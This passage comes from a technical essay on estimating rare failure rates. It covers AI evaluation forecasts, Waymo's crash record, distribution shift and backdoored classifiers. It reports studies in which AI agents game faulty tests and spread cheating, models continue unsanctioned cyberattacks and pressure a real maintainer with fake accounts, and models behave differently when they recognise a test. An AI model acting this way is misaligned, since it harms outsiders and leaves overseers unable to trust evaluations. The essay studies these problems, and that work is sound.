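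They built an example of such a jump. They instructed a model never to reveal a password, then tested it with prompts that were mostly moderately hard attempts to extract it. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No better way of fitting the line would help if scores on the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

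The problem also appears with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result is more worrying for anyone planning a release than that of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. The difference may be because Jones and colleagues' queries about each substance all came from one model following one instruction, and so were more alike than real users' messages.

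Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords, and by a factor of 14 for an agent navigating a grid with rare traps. But fine-tuning can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking a new password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50. The main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would directly raise a risk score. Training still needs examples of the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested only kinds of prompts that the model had trained on, so the method may not help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

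### Estimating from the network's internals

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the evaluator can't find any input that triggers the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, but anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability that a random input will produce it, about $2^{-256}$, by treating the output as random.

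The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a similar method for neural networks in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). A second network, attached to the model, would output 1 when it detects a catastrophic output. The evaluator describes the inputs with a normal distribution, specified by a mean and a covariance matrix, and uses the weights to calculate the distribution this produces at the next layer. That distribution won't be normal, so the evaluator replaces it with the closest normal distribution and moves on to the next layer. The final result is an estimate of the probability that the detector outputs 1, obtained without running any inputs through the network.

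Part of the motivation is that a model might behave well whenever it classifies an input as a likely test. Searching for bad inputs might never catch such a model. But it would probably, on rare occasions, misclassify a test as real use and misbehave, and the centre hopes to detect that small probability without finding an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

These calculations need simplifying assumptions, most often that parts of the network vary independently. In one of the centre's examples, the detector responds only when all 20 features are present, each of which occurs in one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is $10^{-40}$, but it would be one in 100 if the same inputs activated all 20. Engineers made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that separately written programs fail independently and multiplied their failure rates.

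Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's first choice after a prompt of random tokens. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts, and measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could use 65,536 runs.

Quadratic logit decomposition, the main method based on internals, records the network's final activations on 65,536 random prompts. It splits each activation into a part that matters for the target token and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder to make 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that produce the token, and it is accurate if the two parts are independent. Two versions of importance sampling, which search for prompts that favour the token, did better. All three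 methods did clearly better than ordinary sampling.

The ranking of methods depends partly on how estimates of zero are scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those rates in a real evaluation. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

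Parulekar and Liu add a third approach, multilevel splitting, which reaches a very rare event through a chain of more common ones. It keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Nine steps that each keep a tenth would give an estimate of one in a billion. Multilevel splitting was generally the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason, although it isn't guaranteed to overestimate on another model.

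The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture. *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this conjecture the "matching sampling principle": a method with a good enough explanation of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. The center hopes such a method would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

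So far the strongest results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend the layer-by-layer calculation by also tracking how far each distribution departs from normal. They prove that for wide enough networks of fixed depth, this can beat sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and small target errors. In an experiment, they used the computing time of 5,695 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to match that accuracy. The advantage shrinks in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

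Safety estimates are needed for trained networks rather than ones with random weights, and training adds structure that these calculations don't take into account. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. If this worked, it would address the cattle-grid problem directly, but it is still a research programme.

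### Savings and assumptions

A test with no failures gives a bound on the failure rate, while the faster methods estimate the rate or forecast cases not yet seen. Some of these methods provide error bars, but the error bars account only for sampling error, not for the chance that the added assumption is false.

| Method | Saving | Assumption added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free trials | None | None beyond independent, representative cases | Bound |
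| Importance sampling, driving (Shuo Feng and colleagues) | 1,000 to 100,000 times | The traffic model is right and the test covers every kind of crash | Estimate |
| Importance sampling, language models (Angell and colleagues) | 10 to 20 times | The altered model gives every kind of harmful answer often enough | Estimate |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Up to 30 times, for sorting prompts | The trend stays straight up to the original model | Estimate |
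| Line through the ten highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Worst-query forecasts for deployments 10 to 900 times the evaluation | The tail is straight and the sample includes the worst kinds of query | Forecast |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial cases | Two parts of the activations are independent | Estimate |
| Layer-by-layer calculation (Wu and colleagues) | About 1,100 times at one in 570,000 | Random weights and normally distributed inputs | Estimate |

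The factors aren't comparable from row to row. For Angell and colleagues, the factor is how many times fewer samples they need to match ordinary sampling. For Jones and colleagues, it is only how far they extrapolated, and more than a quarter of their forecasts missed by over a factor of ten. The 4.3 billion artificial cases contain much less information than 4.3 billion real runs, because they all come from the same 65,536 prompts.

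## Building the evidence in operation: driverless cars

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. They concluded that test-driving could not settle the question before release. Ten years later, one company's cars have driven almost exactly the distance they calculated, nearly all of it after the service opened to the public.

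### The forecast and the record

Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as an independent trial, so the zero-failure formula gives the distance without a death that would show a rate no higher than this, at 95 per cent confidence:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

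A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to put an upper bound on their death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It published this total in late September (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), and it was still the company's latest in late November. According to Waymo (2026), its cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week, so they need less than six weeks to match a year's driving by RAND's hypothetical fleet.

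For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a rate of 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its percentages imply three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact upper bound for a count of rare events over a long distance comes from the Poisson distribution. It is the expected number of crashes $\mu$ at which seeing three or fewer has a probability of only 5 per cent:

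$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}\right)=0.05,$$

which gives $\mu=7.75$. Dividing by 271.3 gives at most 0.029 crashes per million miles. The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The last column treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (implied) | Per million miles | Upper bound, 95% | Human benchmark | Reduction of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
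| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 86% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 78% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 | 80% |

These bounds are enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, if the benchmarks are roughly right.

The record doesn't settle the question about deaths. With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give a bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. But there has been at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died. Counting that one death raises the bound to 1.75.

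RAND's benchmark does not quite match Waymo's data, because it counts people killed on all roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, and the average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), described below, found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on the ordinary streets of four cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against this benchmark, a record with one fatal crash would pass, but two would give a bound of 2.3 and fail. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period and outside the five areas that these figures cover.

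### Testing the comparison

Waymo's staff built the human benchmarks from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They left out freeways and weighted the crash rates towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and only 0.10 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the serious crashes expected of human drivers. If its benchmark were as low as Phoenix's, the expected total would fall from about 57 to 33. The upper bound of 7.75 crashes would still be 76 per cent below that.

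Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the injury benchmark to correct for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, so if police miss any of these crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

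The count of three is uncertain because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report rates someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks the case "unknown" until it obtains the report. Waymo's figures through December 2025 also implied three serious crashes, so the count did not rise over the next 100 million miles. Yet The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* lists a collision in June 2026 in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The count may well rise, but even ten serious crashes would give a bound of 0.063 per million miles, 70 per cent below the benchmark.

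In *Rise of the machines*, an independent IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, they counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Overall, its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

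That agreement is partly luck. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49, because Teoh and colleagues neither correct for unreported crashes nor weight towards busy districts. They also leave out Waymo crashes too minor for a police report, which lowers Waymo's rate to 0.28. A deliberately harsh comparison, of Waymo's own higher rate of 0.67 with the lower human benchmark, would give a reduction of 55 per cent. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the analyst's method.

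Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove nearly half of its recent California miles without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off show about the same reduction.

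These numbers are also an imperfect measure of Waymo's own failures. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, so most of the count consists of other people's mistakes. The count also omits one of Waymo's worst mistakes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

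The 271 million miles combine every version of the software since the service began. About four fifths of them were driven after 2024, but even those don't come from one fixed policy. A new version with no prior record would need 14.3 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, which would take less than four weeks at the present pace. RAND's 275 million miles without a death would take about 69 weeks. If Waymo replaces its software more often than that, no version will drive enough miles to meet RAND's figure on its own.

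### Why the evidence came too late for the first release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. With no serious crashes, that distance gives an upper bound on the serious crash rate of about 40 per million miles, 400 times the human rate in Phoenix. By then the company had also driven more than 20 million miles in autonomous mode, almost all with a person ready to take over. If we ignore their help and assume no deaths, the upper bound on the fatality rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times RAND's benchmark. Nobody could have collected the present evidence without first putting the cars on the road.

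Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and bases the decision to release on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some of Waymo's evidence comes from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results, like those from accelerated track tests of automated cars, depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. The first release therefore rested on engineering judgement, and the record since then supports that judgement as far as injuries are concerned.

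### Starting from a limited belief

A safety case should give the evaluator at least some confidence before the car drives its first mile. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to combine that confidence with evidence from road miles, without inventing a full prior distribution. The evaluator states one belief, for example 90 per cent confidence that the fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

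Write $p$ for the human rate, $\epsilon$ for a hundredth of it, and $\theta$ for the prior confidence. If nobody has died, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the evaluator's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

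Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$, with $\theta=0.9$, gives

$$n=\frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p-\epsilon}=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.079\times10^{-8}}\approx 69\text{ million miles},$$

a quarter of RAND's figure. With a prior confidence of only 10 per cent, the answer is 476 million.

The prior reduces the number of miles needed. Those 69 million miles raise the evaluator's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, so the initial 90 per cent has to rest on other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, together with the track record of similar systems. This seems reasonable for a mechanical fault, but it is hard to see how it could justify 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold reduction when other drivers cause many of the crashes. Waymo's rate of serious crashes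 is about 19 times lower than that of human drivers, which is excellent but still far short of a hundredfold reduction.

Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The larger figure assumes that no car could have a fatality rate below one in $10^{15}$ miles. The least favourable prior then puts the good cars at that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them. If the evaluator instead assumes that no car could have a rate below $\epsilon$, the required distance is about 500 million miles. An evaluator trying to be cautious can easily overlook the need for a sensible limit on how good the car could be.

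The method also covers a change of software or city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the evaluator is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs 19 million more miles without a death. If the evaluator is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The requirement can be higher because the strong prior belief was about the old version. That belief applies to the new version only if the new version is no worse, and the old version's miles can't remove a 20 per cent doubt about that.

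### Bounds that survive repeated checking

A company that expands in stages will look at its crash data every week, but an ordinary 95 per cent bound is valid for one look, after a distance fixed in advance. Suppose a car causes serious crashes at exactly the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, and its developer checks continuously and approves it as soon as the exact upper bound on its crash rate falls below 0.21. The chance of wrongly approving the car is 5 per cent at the first opportunity, after 14.3 million miles, rises to about 9 per cent by 30 million, and approaches 100 per cent if the checks continue indefinitely.

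Confidence sequences, which the statisticians Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, solve this problem. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every mile, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds are true at once, so the developer can check at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build a confidence sequence uses a bet against each possible crash rate $\lambda$. The bet starts at 1 and compares $\lambda$ with a rate one tenth as high. After $m$ million miles and $k$ crashes it is worth

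$$M=0.1^{\,k}\,e^{0.9\lambda m}.$$

It grows with every mile without a crash and loses nine tenths of its value with each crash. If $\lambda$ is the true rate, the bet is fair and its average value stays at 1. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's that covers all times together, then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. The evaluator excludes every rate whose bet has reached $1/\delta$, which leaves the bound

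$$\lambda\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+k\ln 10}{0.9\,m}.$$

With no crashes, the developer can exclude the human rate at 95 per cent confidence after 15.9 million miles, compared with 14.3 million for a single look. Each crash adds 12.2 million miles. For Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the bound is 0.041 per million miles, compared with 0.029 for the exact single-look bound. These modest increases allow the developer to check the data at any time. Betting on one tenth of the human rate works poorly for common crashes, for which a ratio closer to one, or an average over several ratios, is better. The evaluator must choose the ratio or average before seeing the data.

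The same idea can be used to detect an unsafe car. One can bet that the car's rate of serious crashes is twice the human rate. The value of this bet doubles with each serious crash and is multiplied by $e^{-0.21}$ for each million miles driven. Five serious crashes in the first 2 million miles would bring it to 21, enough to conclude at 95 per cent confidence that the car is worse than a human driver.

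Repeated software updates remain a difficulty. If the software changes during the test, passing shows only that the crash rate was below the human rate for some of the miles, and an older version may have driven those miles. The developer has to restart the count for each major version or argue that the new version is no worse than the old one.

### When it is reasonable to learn from use

Learning this way requires early failures to be survivable and visible. Waymo's first year in Phoenix was survivable because even if its cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, they would have had only 0.07 serious crashes on average over 74,000 miles. By 2024 Waymo was driving 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix, which provided more evidence. Staged releases of frontier language models follow a similar plan, but a small first stage limits the damage only if no single failure can be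 catastrophic.

One bad failure may still end a programme. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber and Cruise each shut down their driverless programme after one notorious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Failures can also happen together, which breaks the assumption that miles are independent. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 the cars of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed. A record of millions of good miles does not limit how many cars one shared fault can stop at once.

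How much outsiders can learn about the safety of driverless cars depends on the reporting rules. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, and China publishes no crash data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The rules can also change midway, and Waymo (2025) had to drop its comparison of minor crashes after regulators raised the threshold for reporting them.

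Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash counts. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Its cars had also driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions and said that it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025. A year later the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most known incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

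## When the test does not represent use

Waymo's crash record comes from the streets where its cars carry passengers. Most other tests take place outside the setting where the policy will be used, and a bound computed from them applies only to the failure rate on the test distribution, the situations from which the test cases came. The failure rate on the deployment distribution, the situations that arise in use, can be much higher even if the two distributions look alike.

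### How much a small difference costs

Call the test distribution $Q$ and the deployment distribution $P$, and write $R_Q$ and $R_P$ for the policy's failure rates on them. Two inequalities connect these rates. One uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of cases. The cases on which the policy fails are one such set, so

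$$R_P\le R_Q+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The other uses the largest density ratio $M$, the greatest factor by which any case is more common in use than in the test. No failure can become more than $M$ times as common, so

$$R_P\le M\,R_Q,\qquad M=\max_x\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose three million trials without a failure have shown that $R_Q$ is at most one in a million, but 1 per cent of queries in use are of a kind that the test left out. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the bound on $R_P$ is 1.0001 per cent, about ten thousand times the original. At a billion queries a day, the limit rises from 1,000 failures a day to about 10 million. The density-ratio inequality gives no bound, because $M$ is infinite. These results allow for the worst case, in which the policy fails on every query of the omitted kind, but the test results do not rule it out.

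Including even a few queries of the new kind in the test would help. If they made up one in 10,000 test cases, $M$ would be 100 and the bound would be one in 10,000. Testing the new kind separately would be even better. About 30,000 such queries without a failure would show that the new kind adds at most one in a million to the overall failure rate.

This repair requires knowing what the new queries are. Showing that nothing important has changed is much harder. If someone picks a case from $P$ or $Q$ with equal probability, the best possible guesser will identify its source with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. So if the total variation distance is 1 per cent, nobody could tell test cases from real ones more than 50.5 per cent of the time. Few tests of AI systems are likely to match real use nearly that closely.

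### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A neural network that represents the meaning of sentences gave almost the same averages, 0.19 and 0.055.

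Unsurprisingly, the harmful requests in a benchmark resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary conversation. The comparison shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but Kaur notes that they may still be close to what attackers send. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The similarity scores can't be used in either inequality, because they are neither total variation distances nor density ratios. On two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a clean result on one may not carry over even to the other.

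### Changes in tasks and tools

A bound can fail when one sentence is added to the instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of 60 agents working alone, 4 cheated, which gives an upper bound on the cheating rate of about 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In another experiment on similar problems, the instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 agents working alone (44 per cent) cheated.

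Moving from questions to long tasks can matter as much. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well language models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

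In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A bound based on the model's answers to questions would have been misleading about what it did while working. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked after saying that an attack would do harm.

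A new tool can remove whatever was preventing a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, never attempted to deliver an attack. But its written reasoning for stopping short was usually about a practical obstacle rather than the harm or the rules. In the runs Mythos 5 did not finish, the reasons were similar, such as having no working email account. A bound from such a test may not hold once the same model has an email account.

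### Users who search for failures

Someone trying to break a model chooses each query based on the last answer, so the queries are not independent draws. If one random variant of a request in a million succeeds, a program that tries a million variants has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. Whoever runs the program can then publish that variant. If copies of it come to make up one query in 1,000, the failure rate rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000, even though the model has not changed.

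Attackers also don't have to search at random. Kaur lists published attacks that put a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. A test of resistance to attackers has to use attack campaigns and count each campaign as a single trial. Kaur thinks the most important open question for this kind of analysis is how well adaptive attacks can find very rare harms.

Some failures are impossible to find by searching. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can add a component that checks whether certain digits of an application form a valid digital signature for the rest. If they do, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Anyone with the secret key can then get a loan approved by changing,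 say, the last digits of the amount requested.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Any held-out bound on the error rate is still valid, because applications almost never contain a valid signature by chance, but it does not protect against a customer who has bought one. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, the tester has limited computing power and the trainer is malicious. It concerns classifiers and does not show that any existing language model has such a backdoor.

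The proof for arbitrary classifiers also assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A tester who can inspect the weights may find the extra component. For two simple types of network, however, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that stay hidden even from this tester, under further cryptographic assumptions. A few more rounds of training might not remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

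An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is less powerful, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows. The attack works only if ordinary training can learn the secret rule from labelled examples, and then a defender with as many examples can rerun the training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs access to the weights and enough examples of the trigger, which a clean test does not supply.

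### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose it would misbehave in a share $f$ of cases that it takes for real use, and never in cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $s$ of test cases and the rest are otherwise typical, the failure rate in the test is $(1-s)f$. Hence

$$f=\frac{R_Q}{1-s}.$$

If the model recognises 99 per cent of test cases, three million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 30,000, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials gives a bound. More test cases of the same kind lower the bound on $(1-s)f$ but leave $s$ unchanged. Combining several kinds of test may not help either. Kaur argues that if the model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the combined results can't provide more evidence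 than that strategy reveals.

Evaluators can't observe $s$ directly, but they can read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. For the 100 simulated challenges, the table's first column of figures shows how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The next shows how often it concluded in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's, and all ran without their usual cybersecurity filters.

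| Model | Attempted delivery | Concluded that results were fabricated | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
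| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

A model that recognises a simulation may attack more readily than it would in use, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or it may hold back, because it suspects a test of its own conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether models continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

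A model may also be able to recognise more than its written reasoning shows. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of cases, although the question may have prompted the thought. Even a recognition rate of 45 per cent would less than double a bound under the formula above. The correction becomes large as the rate approaches 100 per cent, where small errors in measuring the rate also matter most.

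More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. In the pre-release test described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute simulated everything so that no outsider could be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in this kind of simulation, GPT-6 Astra nearly always concluded that the results were fake.

Bad behaviour in a simulation is still a reason for concern, because a model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

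### Agents that influence one another

Independence also fails when agents can see one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated.

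Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest did so 2 per cent of the time.

Contagion of this kind can make a bound estimated from isolated agents far too low. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of cheating unprompted. The chance that at least one of 256 independent agents cheats is then 23 per cent. If the cheating spreads to 30 per cent of the network, the average failure rate per agent is about 6.8 per cent, 68 times the rate for an agent alone. A spontaneous cheat may not spread this far, since Vaid's planted agents cheated again in every round.

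As with robot rollouts, the evaluator can count each whole network as one trial and bound the share of networks in which too many agents cheat, but a low bound requires many networks. If none of twelve networks had too many cheating agents, the bound would still be 22 per cent, even though the networks contain 3,072 agents.

Vaid's results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. If those runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate of cheating in such runs would be 3.5 per cent. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, so a test of one combination is a poor guide to another.

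### Tests from real traffic

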